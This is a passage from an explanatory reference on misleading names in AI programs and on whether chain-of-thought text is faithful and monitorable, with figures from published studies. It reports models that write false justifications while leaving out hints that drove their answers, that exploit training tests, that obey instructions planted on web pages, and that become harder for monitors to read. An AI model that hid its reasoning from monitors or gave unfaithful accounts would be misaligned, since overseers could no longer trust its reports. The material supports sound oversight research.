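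A reliable checker is still useful because it can reject a bad answer. In the journey scaffold, line 5 does this by deciding whether the plan goes ahead, while line 6 passes the comments on. Valmeekam and colleagues recommend a design called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes plans and an ordinary program verifies each one. They report that it solved 82% of a sample of the block problems and 70% of the delivery problems with ordinary language models. In this design, the name CRITIC is as safe as SORT, since anyone can state what the verifier checks and test it. But the verifier's approval covers only the rules somebody wrote down, as with the proof about the HARMFUL list.

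Designers also put role names in the prompt, as in "You are the CRITIC" or "You are an expert planner". Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in "When 'A Helpful Assistant' Is Not Really Helpful", tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models. Adding a role did not improve accuracy. Basil and colleagues (2025), in "Playing Pretend", tested roles with six newer models on difficult multiple-choice questions. Expert roles generally made no significant difference, while roles such as a toddler tended to lower the score.

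A model can therefore take on a role's ignorance more easily than its expertise, which makes sense because the word "toddler" can stop it from using knowledge it has, while "expert" can't add any. Planning and criticism differ from answering factual questions, though, so a role name might still usefully change what sort of faults a model looks for. A designer can check this with the 40-plan test above by adding a row for "You are an expert CRITIC" and a row with no role.

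### Names that the model chooses

In some scaffolds the language model writes the names itself. Conjecture's roadmap discusses Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs, called skills, that later skills can reuse. Conjecture argues that people can read the skills because they are ordinary code, which is an advantage over knowledge stored in a network's parameters. It considers names such as craftChest.js very sensible but others, including catchFiveFishSafely.js, badly abstracted.

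Besides being a bad abstraction, catchFiveFishSafely.js has a problem with the word "Safely" in its name. A tester can check whether the code does anything about danger, such as looking for hostile creatures or retreating when the player's health is low. If it only casts a fishing line until it has five fish, the name is a wishful mnemonic that no human wrote. The name may then mislead people, and it may also lead GPT-4 to pick this skill from a list the next time it needs a safe way to get food.

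## Checking reasoning that a model writes in English

Many language models now write pages of English before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and the companies that sell the models usually present it as reasoning. Any sentence in it can be doubtful in the same way as "Safely", the only doubtful word in the name catchFiveFishSafely.js. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers and then writes "let me verify this". We would expect a person who wrote that to go on to check the result. McDermott's complaint about a loop called UNDERSTAND applies to the model's sentence too, because the words describe an activity that nobody has yet shown to take place.

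A model that learned from human writing can produce the words people use when they check something, even if it checks nothing, so reading the text more closely won't show whether the model checked anything. Researchers instead change the text, or plant something that the text ought to mention, and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four changes on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people called Huhulians own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of all Huhulians have at least four? The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and picked that option. The tests work like this:

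1. Cut the text off after each sentence in turn, and ask for the answer at once. If the model picks 7.2% before it has written anything, the sentences didn't produce the answer.
2. Put a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue from there. With 24% changed to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. (Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, but the right answer, 7.2%, is slightly closer.)
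3. Reword the text without changing its meaning. If the answers get worse, the exact wording mattered in some way that a reader wouldn't notice.
4. Replace the whole text with dots. If the model does just as well, it needed only the extra processing, not the words.

Rewording made little difference to accuracy, and dots were no better than having no text. The effect of cuts and mistakes depended on the questions. In this table, a score of 0 means that the change never affected the answer, and a higher score means that the answer depended more on the text:

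| Questions | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with it | Score for cuts | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the algebra problems, the model's written reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time. On school science questions it hardly ever did, so readers can learn very little from a sensible explanation there about how the model got its answer. Larger models depended less on their written reasoning on most tasks, probably because they could answer more of the questions without it.

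A model's written reasoning may be accurate even if its answer doesn't depend on that reasoning. Someone who adds two numbers in their head and then writes out the steps may describe exactly what they did. Lanham and colleagues accept this and treat each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

### Planting a hint

A text can affect the answer and still leave out the main reason for it. To look for this, a tester can plant a reason:

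1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to C.
4. Count how many of those texts mention the hint.

Suppose the answer changes to the hinted option on 40 of 100 questions, and 10 of those 40 texts mention the hint, a rate of 25%. A model's answers vary between runs, so the tester should also repeat the questions with no hint. If 4 of the 100 answers change to the hinted option anyway, the hint caused only about 36 of the changes, and the rate is nearer 28%.

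Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023). In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), using models trained to write long reasoning. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives the figure as 1–20%, but if those averages are right, the rate must have been higher in some settings. By either account,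 most of the texts left out a hint that had changed the answer. The Anthropic researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object that a text can be faithful without naming the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), they replaced each text that had failed the hint test with three dots and counted the text as faithful if the answer changed. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the texts that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

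A hint may shape the text, and the text may then produce the answer. The dots test shows that the text does affect the answer, while the hint test shows that the text hides the hint's influence. Similarly, a judge who takes a bribe may still need to write out a legal argument to reach the verdict, but nobody can learn from the argument why the party who paid him won. The hint's absence from the text matters more than the dots result for a claim that the model's reasoning is transparent.

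*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 test by Young in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 models that anyone can download. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. The paper also cites a finding that training a model only on whether its answers are correct lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. Researchers define faithfulness differently, so scores from different tests can't be compared directly.

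No single test is enough, because a text can fail in different ways. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match the tests to the failures:

| What may be wrong with the text | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| It justifies an answer that something else determined | Plant a hint |
| The model needs to write it, but it doesn't describe the computation | Cut it or insert a mistake |
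| The exact wording carries information that readers miss | Reword it |

### Whether "let me verify" marks a check

Researchers sometimes label sentences by their wording. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025), the guidelines for marking a sentence as "Verify" include looking for keywords such as "Let me double-check" and "Let's confirm". This is a reasonable way to label what a sentence expresses, but the label becomes a wishful mnemonic if somebody counts the "Verify" sentences and reports how often the model checked its work.

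Deleting the sentence is a poor test of whether it marks a check. A real check of a correct answer changes nothing, just as a working smoke alarm does nothing when there is no fire. The tester has to supply the fire. Suppose a model writes:

```
17 × 24 = 408. Let me verify this: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68,
and 340 + 68 = 408.
```

The tester changes the first 408 to 418, deletes everything after "Let me verify this:", and lets the model continue. If the model works out 408 and corrects the first line, it checked the sum. If it writes that 340 + 78 = 418 and moves on, it only imitated a check. The tester repeats this with many sums and leaves half of them correct, as with the 40 plans given to the CRITIC, because a model that changes right answers as often as wrong ones isn't checking.

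*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports an experiment without planted errors. The researchers tracked the probability that a model gave to its eventual answer at each step of the text. The answer the model had settled on never changed during any of the 1,704 steps they examined, which came from 314 cases. In about 90% of the steps, the probability moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers argue that real checking would sometimes have led to a revision. But they had already classed these steps as confabulated, so the result is only weak evidence of what share of all checking sentences are empty.

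*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* mentions a related finding that changing a step has no effect on the answer once the text is 70–85% complete. Final checks often come after that point.

But some evidence suggests that the checks a model writes can help it correct its answers. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), researchers trained models to state how confident they were, and found that nearly all the answers the models corrected involved explicit checking. This doesn't show that written checks usually help, because a model could also write many checks that lead to no correction.

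The frequency of words like "wait" and "but" can also change for reasons unrelated to the problem. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) took nearly finished reasoning texts, lengthened the prompt in front of them, and had the model continue. With 16,000 extra tokens, the share of continuations containing "wait" fell from 11% to 5%, and the share containing "but" from 46% to 20%. The model also stopped reasoning more than twice as often. The longer prompt may have made the model check its work less, or it may only have made the model use these words less. Either way, their frequency depends on more than how much there was to check.

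### The case against "thinking"

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University wants people to stop calling this text thinking or reasoning. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) cite McDermott's paper, call the usual terms wishful, and prefer "intermediate tokens" or "derivational trace". In effect, they apply the renaming test to the word "thought".

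The best-known example Kambhampati and colleagues discuss is the "aha moment". The developers of DeepSeek R1 highlighted a passage where the model wrote "aha", as though it had suddenly realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person who says "aha" is reporting a change that has already happened inside them, whereas the model's next step differs from the one before only because its input is one token longer. This is a good argument against imagining a private moment of insight, but it doesn't show that the word has no effect, since a single added token can change everything the model writes next. A tester could delete "aha" and see whether the model still changes its approach.

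They also point out that readability can be an added extra. An earlier version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its text. DeepSeek retrained the model to write readable English, and according to Kambhampati and colleagues its accuracy fell, with no measured improvement in whether the text was valid. (Their own vocabulary isn't entirely neutral either. They write that the models "babble".)

The group's main experiment uses text that an ordinary program can check line by line. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes of 30 by 30 squares. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the search program A* had explored it, and the correct route. For a maze that starts at (1,3) and ends at (2,5), the record might include these lines, with an explanation on the right:

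```
create 1 4 c1 c2     reached (1,4), 1 step from the start
                     and at least 2 from the goal
close  1 4 c1 c2     finished exploring from (1,4)
```

A checking program follows the record and rejects it if, for example, it goes through a wall. The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and routes, but gave each maze the search record of a different maze. Here are the results on new mazes of the same type:

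| Text in the training examples | Correct routes | Share of those with a valid record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | |
| The maze's own search record | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Another maze's search record | 83.3% | 0% |

The models trained on irrelevant records did slightly better. On another type of maze, with caves and loops, models trained on the right records found 56.2% of the routes, and models trained on irrelevant ones found 89.1%. When the researchers varied the share of swapped records, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the share approached 100%. They interpret this as a sign that consistent text matters more than meaningful text.

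So a model can benefit greatly from writing text that has nothing to do with the problem. Text that helps can also be meaningful, since the models trained on the right records nearly always wrote valid records for the routes they got right, at least on familiar mazes. On searches longer than any in training, about half of their correct routes had valid records. Further training that rewarded only correct routes raised the cave models' accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct routes with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This agrees with the evidence from larger models that rewarding answers alone makes the text less faithful.

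The maze models had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and had never processed English, so findings about them may not apply to models that have. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after retraining an existing language model with 8 billion parameters.

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that people who need to trust an answer should verify the answer itself. This works well for a maze, where anyone can check the route, but less well for judging whether a model with access to a company's computers intends to do something it shouldn't. In that case, there may be no answer to verify until the damage is done.

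### When the model needs the text

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere defend monitoring such models in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They argue that on hard enough tasks a model can't avoid using its written reasoning as working memory.

The argument depends on how a transformer, the usual design for language models, works. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only as a written token. Suppose a calculation has *n* steps that must come one after another, and each step takes one of the model's *L* layers. Then the model must write something down at least this many times:

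⌈n/L⌉ − 1

The brackets mean "round up". A model with 60 layers that needs 200 steps must run at least 4 times, because 200/60 rounds up to 4. It must write down an intermediate result between runs, so at least 3 times. The results by Lanham and colleagues fit this, since the written reasoning mattered most on algebra, where the model did badly without it, and least on school science.

The argument shows that the text must contain information the model uses, but not that this information is in English. The same calculation would work if the model wrote its intermediate results in gensyms. For the second point, Korbak and colleagues rely on the separate observation that models learn from human writing to use words roughly as people do, and they say this may not last.

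Reading a model's written reasoning has caught real misbehaviour. Models that exploited flaws in their training tests, manipulated data or obeyed instructions planted on a website have written things like "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A log of actions might show only the transfer. More recently, Exame reports, OpenAI looked for written suspicions that the model was being tested, which an action log would be even less likely to show. In a study of six models, these suspicions appeared in between 57% and 83.7% of the attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real coding sessions.

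The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Korbak and colleagues accept that the text is an incomplete record, and a monitor doesn't need a complete one. An admission is a good reason to investigate even if the rest of the text is padding. The absence of one is much weaker evidence. Suppose a hint influences half of a model's answers, and the model mentions it in 25% of those cases and never otherwise. When the text doesn't mention the hint, the chance that it influenced the answer is

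(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%

which is hardly lower than the 50% the reader started with.

Researchers therefore distinguish a faithful text from a monitorable one, which lets a reader tell what the model is doing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two parts of monitorability, legibility and coverage. Legibility, used more narrowly here than elsewhere in this reference, is whether a person can follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. For example, the sentence "Let me verify this" is legible but adds nothing to coverage.

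More text can even make a monitor miss more violations. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, looked for violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records with a violation when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full chain of thought. The public account doesn't include the number of records or an explanation of the result. A plausible explanation for an action may have persuaded the monitor, much as readable names can persuade a person, though two models from one family may also miss the same problems.

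### What developers reported in 2026

Models can sometimes avoid showing their reasons. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the fuller safety report, which attributes the decrease to a fall in how far the model's written reasoning "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior".

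The overview also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the system that raised the flags reads the chain of thought, part of the difference could arise because Astra's reveals less. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal and says the findings show the need for methods that don't rely on the chain of thought.

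Astra's design may have contributed. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses a "looped" transformer, which passes the text through the same layers several times before writing the next token. In the example above, looping 60 layers four times would allow 240 steps, so the 200-step calculation would no longer need any writing. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the design. The experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might take the design further, until models reason with no readable text at all.

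Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how much models can do without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they write. Better basic training and some design changes increased what models could do without writing. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they wrote. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. This weakens the argument from hard tasks, because models will need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks.

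Other developers report similar trouble. Davies and Bearman, who reviewed public reports up to mid-October 2026, quote Google DeepMind as saying that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though its text remains legible and informative. Anthropic's reports show some unfaithful reasoning in every recent model, with less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish full sets of faithfulness tests, and outsiders can seldom run their own. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that these companies also don't show users the actual reasoning text of their main models, and that OpenAI's users see a summary. Anyone who calls such a product transparent because its reasoning is readable is therefore relying on a second text, which has to be tested against the original.

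Training may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its text is informative about its own output. The quantity they use is mutual information:

I(text; output) = H(output) − H(output | text)

H measures uncertainty, as in the formula for leakage in concept bottleneck models, so a text earns more reward the more information it gives a reader about the output. The researchers used this reward on three models after other training had made their text less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. In principle, a text in a private code could earn the same reward as one in plain English, so somebody still has to check that people can read it.

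## Testing the people who read the names

A test of whether a program is legible has to measure what its readers get right about it. The rubric in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* measures something weaker, since it can count reasoning as legible even if it is confused or uninformative about the model's answer. McDermott worried about people who follow every word and still misunderstand the program. A tester can detect this by asking readers to predict what the program will do, then running it to check their predictions.

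### Developers without the names

Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, asked nine professional developers to work out what six short routines from popular Java libraries do. They hid the name of each routine. For each one, some developers saw the original variable names and others saw *a*, *b*, *c* and so on. The second group didn't have to manage with letters throughout, because after each answer, or after ten minutes, the researchers revealed some of the real names. The clock ran until the developer gave a correct answer:

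| Routine | Minutes with the original names | Minutes starting from letters |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse part of a list | 2.5–8 | 7–19 |
| Find the first of several strings | 2–7 | 12.5–22 |
| Collect the text between two tags | 6–15 | 15–18 |
| Repeat a string | 3.5–6.5 | 5–11 |
| Replace characters | 4.5–10, but half were wrong | 8–12, all correct |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. All six developers who started with the first routine's names replaced by letters missed that it stops one place before the end position, although a "-1" in the code shows this. They noticed when they saw the name endIndexExclusive.

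In the last row, by contrast, the names misled most of the developers who saw them. The routine takes a string and two lists of characters, and replaces each character of the string that appears in the first list with the one in the same position in the second. Given "hello", "el" and "ip", it returns "hippo". The lists are called searchChars and replaceChars, and three of the four developers who saw those names soon decided that the routine does an ordinary find-and-replace, which would return "hiplo". One of the three changed his mind after reading more of the code, but the other two didn't.

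In a sixth routine, which shortens a string by cutting out its middle, a variable called targetSting (the typo is in the original) holds a number. Of the developers who saw the original names, one gave up after 21 minutes and another got the routine wrong. Everyone who started with letters in place of the names got it right.

This is weak evidence that a misleading name is worse than none, because the groups were tiny and the developers who started from letters had apparently seen some of the real names before they understood the character-replacing routine. The results fit the idea that reading the code first protects people from a bad name. Avidan and Feitelson hadn't chosen the routines for their bad names, and were surprised to find naming problems in half of them. Such names may be common. In *Exploring Code Comprehension in Scientific Programming* (2025), 50 of 57 research scientists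 reported that names cause them misunderstandings or errors at least sometimes.

### How much good names help

Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017), in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, ran a larger experiment on names that fit. They asked 72 professional C# developers to find a planted mistake in each of several 15-line routines. Every developer worked with full words, abbreviations and single letters. They found 0.78 mistakes a minute with words, 0.65 with abbreviations and 0.66 with letters, so they were about 19% faster with words. The effect size was 0.32, meaning the average gain was about a third as large as the typical variation in that gain between developers. Comments at the top of each routine explained the letters and abbreviations, so the slowdown might be larger if nothing explained them.

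Hofmeister and colleagues give an example of why words help. Here is a login check with a mistake in the last line:

```
user = db.username()
pass = db.password()
return username == user and password == user
```

Descriptive names let a reader see that the program's last comparison is between a password and a username, which doesn't look odd when it is written with letters as p == u1. The reader can use the names to work out what the programmer meant to do and compare that with what the code does. The researchers found no significant effect of names for mistakes that don't depend on meaning, such as a missing bracket.

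Later work mostly agrees. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin and colleagues, 2018) found that 88 Java developers located mistakes about 14% faster with descriptive names than with shorter, vaguer ones, though only the more experienced developers clearly benefited. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) suggests that accurate labels on larger pieces of code also help. However, *Meaningful Identifier Names* (Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues, 2017) found no significant difference in how well people could modify code under different variable names. It also reports that people strongly associate some single letters with particular types and meanings, so gensyms like G31 are better than letters like *i* for a tester who wants names that carry no hints.

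### When the names are wrong

The experiment closest to a renaming test is Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*. Fifty computer science students each had 12 short functions and had to predict the exact output for a given input. They got 40.5% right with the original variable names, 38.7% with meaningless names and 38.0% with misleading ones. With just over 100 answers in each group, the margin of error on these differences is about 12 points, so the overall figures show no clear effect of names on accuracy. The two programming languages gave opposite results, though:

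| Names | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.3% | 37.5% |
| Meaningless | 21.3% | 52.5% |
| Misleading | 26.2% | 50.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names led students to guess from the words, while meaningless names made them trace the code. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the Python difference is small enough to be chance. Response times are better evidence of the effect of misleading names. Among students given misleading names, those who answered correctly tended to take longer than those who answered wrongly, whereas in most other versions the correct answers came faster. Some students probably believed the misleading names and answered quickly.

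The misleading names in this study came at random from other programs. For example, a function that calculates a number sequence became smoothArea. Such a name can look so out of place that the reader stops trusting it. A name like searchChars is more dangerous because it is nearly right. Wishful mnemonics are usually nearly right too, since programmers choose them to describe what they hope the code does, so this experiment may underestimate the harm they do.

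Language models are also sensitive to names in code, though *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) warns against claiming that the models differ categorically from human readers.

### Why knowing better doesn't cure the ELIZA effect

The developers who misread replaceChars had no reason to be suspicious, but people can also be fooled when they know what they are dealing with. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitates a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what the user types and putting the user's own words into stock replies. If someone types "My brother ignores me", a program like this can reply "Tell me more about your brother" without any information about brothers.

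The encyclopedia article *ELIZA effect* quotes the journalist Lee Billings, who wrote that people fully aware they were talking to a simple program still treated it as a thinking being that cared about their problems. Weizenbaum hadn't expected this reaction, and it suggests that a notice reading "this is only a program" may do little good.

In his 1995 essay "The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers", a preface in his book on analogy, Douglas Hofstadter complained about an analogy program with labels like "heat" and "water". *Reading Assignment*, a set of student notes on the essay, quotes his objection that these strings merely "have the same spelling as" the English words.

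The effect is hard to shake off partly because any short description of the program uses those words again. In *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review*, Harkness (2017) quotes passages in which Hofstadter argued that anyone who writes or reads such a description tacitly accepts that the computer is dealing with the idea of heat. Hofstadter then used the phrase "makes an analogy" himself, remarking that it was too charitable but hard to avoid. Gensyms would avoid the problem, but nobody could understand a newspaper article about an analogy between G52 and G97.

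The effect can also go beyond a single word and lead readers to attribute a whole mind to a program. In *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers*, Moson quotes Hofstadter on press coverage of a computer that had helped write a novel in the style of the bestselling author Jacqueline Susann. Hofstadter thought a naive reader would believe that the computer had the same concepts as Susann, including jealousy and sex.

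These are observations and arguments, like McDermott's. They show that the effect exists, but not how often it misleads people about a program's behaviour.

### What people get wrong in a chain of thought

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested readers of chains of thought. They collected texts from the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 easy school maths problems. They then deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

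Each question showed the text up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Exactly one of the four had influenced the target, and the reader had to pick it. In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because when the researchers removed that sentence, the model started to work something else out first. Most people would probably pick the marked sentence that mentions the 60 metres, but removing it didn't matter, presumably because the figure is also in the problem itself.

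Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions each and got 29% right on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The best reader scored 48%. Longer thought, a scientific background and experience with AI made no significant difference. On 25 of the questions, at least half the readers chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40% of the time. On the Qwen-3 texts the average was 20.9%, worse than guessing, because readers' ideas of how the text worked led them away from the answer.

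This test is demanding, and a text can still be useful when its readers fail it. Someone who can't tell which sentence prompted the next may still notice an arithmetic error, such as 3 × 60 = 200. The result counts most against the claim that a reader can see how the model got from one thought to another.

Practice might help, but there is a limit to what any reader can extract. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a text mattered by having the model finish the text many times from before and after that step:

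importance = P(same final answer | text including the step) − P(same final answer | text before the step)

In one geometry problem, two steps both begin "Alternatively, maybe" and suggest that the model has made an error. The first had no effect, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, so its importance is 0.42. When Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the steps that mattered, capable models beat a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score that the noisy measurements allowed. Models trained for the task did much better on texts that ended in a wrong answer but remained poor on those that ended in a right one. Apparently, the wording doesn't contain all the information about which steps matter.

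Real users also read these texts unevenly. In interviews reported by *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some people checked the model's initial plan, some looked at key assumptions, and others looked for repetition as a sign of trouble. Many found the texts too long and had trouble connecting premises with conclusions when the model corrected itself. Two reviewers who both say they read the reasoning may therefore have checked different things. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) adds that even a faithful text can make it hard for a user to find an error.

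### Does the text earn the trust it gets?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge whether a model's answers to hard science and maths problems were right. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were 25 people in each group. The last three columns below show how often people accepted right answers, how often they accepted wrong ones (worked out from the paper's other figures), and how often they judged correctly:

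| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that text | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a milder conclusion. The full text made people more willing to accept answers, but nearly all of the increase was for right answers. Only the arguments for and against helped people reject wrong ones. With about 200 judgements in each group, differences of six or seven points could easily be chance.

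*LLM4Trust* (2026) found a clearer benefit. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations, and the explanations raised accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%. The added confidence can therefore be justified, at least on some tasks.

These experiments measure the effect of showing people the text, but the word "thinking" above the text might have its own effect. A tester can measure that effect by showing two groups the same text, with the heading "Thinking" for one group and "Intermediate tokens" for the other.

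### A small reader audit

An audit of a readable program needs only a few people and an afternoon. For the three-rule heating program, it could go like this:

1. Write 30 questions with definite answers, such as "If somebody adds ACHIEVES(BURN-BOOKS, WARM-ROOM), will the program add DO(BURN-BOOKS)?" In half of them, the English names should suggest the wrong answer, as they do here.
2. Run the program to get the answers. Balance the questions so that "yes" is right half the time, or a reader who always says yes will look perceptive.
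3. Find 20 people who have never seen the program. Give ten of them the English version and ten the gensym version, with the questions translated to match. Each person answers three questions, which makes 30 predictions per version.
4. For each prediction, ask how sure they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100%, and record the time taken.

Here are some invented results:

| Version | Correct, names suggest the right answer | Correct, names suggest the wrong answer | Total correct | Average confidence |
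|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 90% |
| Gensyms | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 70% |

The useful number is

overconfidence = average confidence − share correct

which is 30 points for the English version and zero for the gensyms. The people reading gensyms were often unsure, and they were right about as often as they expected to be. The people reading English were sure because they know what "harmful" means, but the program does not use that knowledge. If names raise confidence by 20 points and accuracy doesn't rise with it, the extra confidence comes from the reader's English and not from a better grasp of the program. If both had risen together, the names would have earned the trust.

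The total depends heavily on the mix of questions. If only 3 of the 30 had been misleading, and people had answered each sort of question as well as before, they would have scored about 87% with the English version and about 73% with the gensyms. An auditor should therefore report the two columns separately and estimate how often the misleading cases come up in use. These cases may be rare, but even one could matter if the program can do serious harm, such as burning books.

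Thirty predictions per version are too few to settle small differences. The 10-point gap between the totals has a margin of error of about 24 points, and reliably detecting a 10-point gap would take around 350 predictions per version. The 30 points of overconfidence are large enough to detect, since a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 18 points. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so recruiting more people is better than asking each person more questions.

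An auditor can test a model's written reasoning in the same way. One group gets the question and the answer, and another group also gets the reasoning. Both groups then predict the model's answer after a specific change to the question, such as a different number. If the group with the reasoning is more confident but no more accurate, the reasoning is readable but doesn't help people understand the model.

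## Choosing names and stating what is transparent

After the checks, a tester has to decide what to call each part of the program and what to tell other people about the program. The names come first, because a claim that uses them repeats any mistake in them.

### Four kinds of name

Rule 2 of the heating program blocks any candidate action that is on the HARMFUL list. A designer who wanted to name the rule could choose from four kinds of name:

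| Kind of name | Example | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gensym | G27 | Suggests nothing false | Nobody can find their way around a large program full of them |
| Mechanism name | BLOCK-LISTED-ACTIONS | Anyone can check it against the code | Becomes false if somebody changes the method |
| Purpose name | ENFORCE-HOUSE-RULES | Tells readers what the rule is for, whatever the method | Needs an agreed definition and a test |
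| Human-ability name | CONSCIENCE | Easy to remember, and can state a theory about people | Promises much more than anyone has tested |

McDermott himself recommended gensyms and mechanism names. Gensyms are mainly for testing, but they also suit anything a program has produced that nobody has examined yet, such as Phineas's PROCESS-1. Mechanism names are the best default for parts of an AI program, though they go out of date when the mechanism changes. If someone replaces the method in a routine called QUICKSORT, the name becomes false, whereas SORT would still be true.

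A designer can often repair a wishful name by naming the source of the value instead of what the value is supposed to mean:

| Name | What puts it there | Safer name |
|---|---|---|
| HARMFUL | Somebody typed the action into a list | ON-HARM-LIST |
| COLD | The thermometer reads below 18°C | SENSOR-BELOW-18 |
| SOLVED, in Norvig's short GPS | Each goal was in the state at some moment | EACH-GOAL-MET-ONCE |
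| PEDESTRIAN | A trained network gave a high score | PEDESTRIAN-DETECTOR-ON |
| PLAN, in the journey scaffold | A language model returned some text | UNCHECKED-PLAN-TEXT |

In a scaffold, the designer can choose one name for the prompt and another for the log. If tests show that the word PLAN in the prompt improves the results, it can stay there, while the variable that people see in the log can be called UNCHECKED-PLAN-TEXT.

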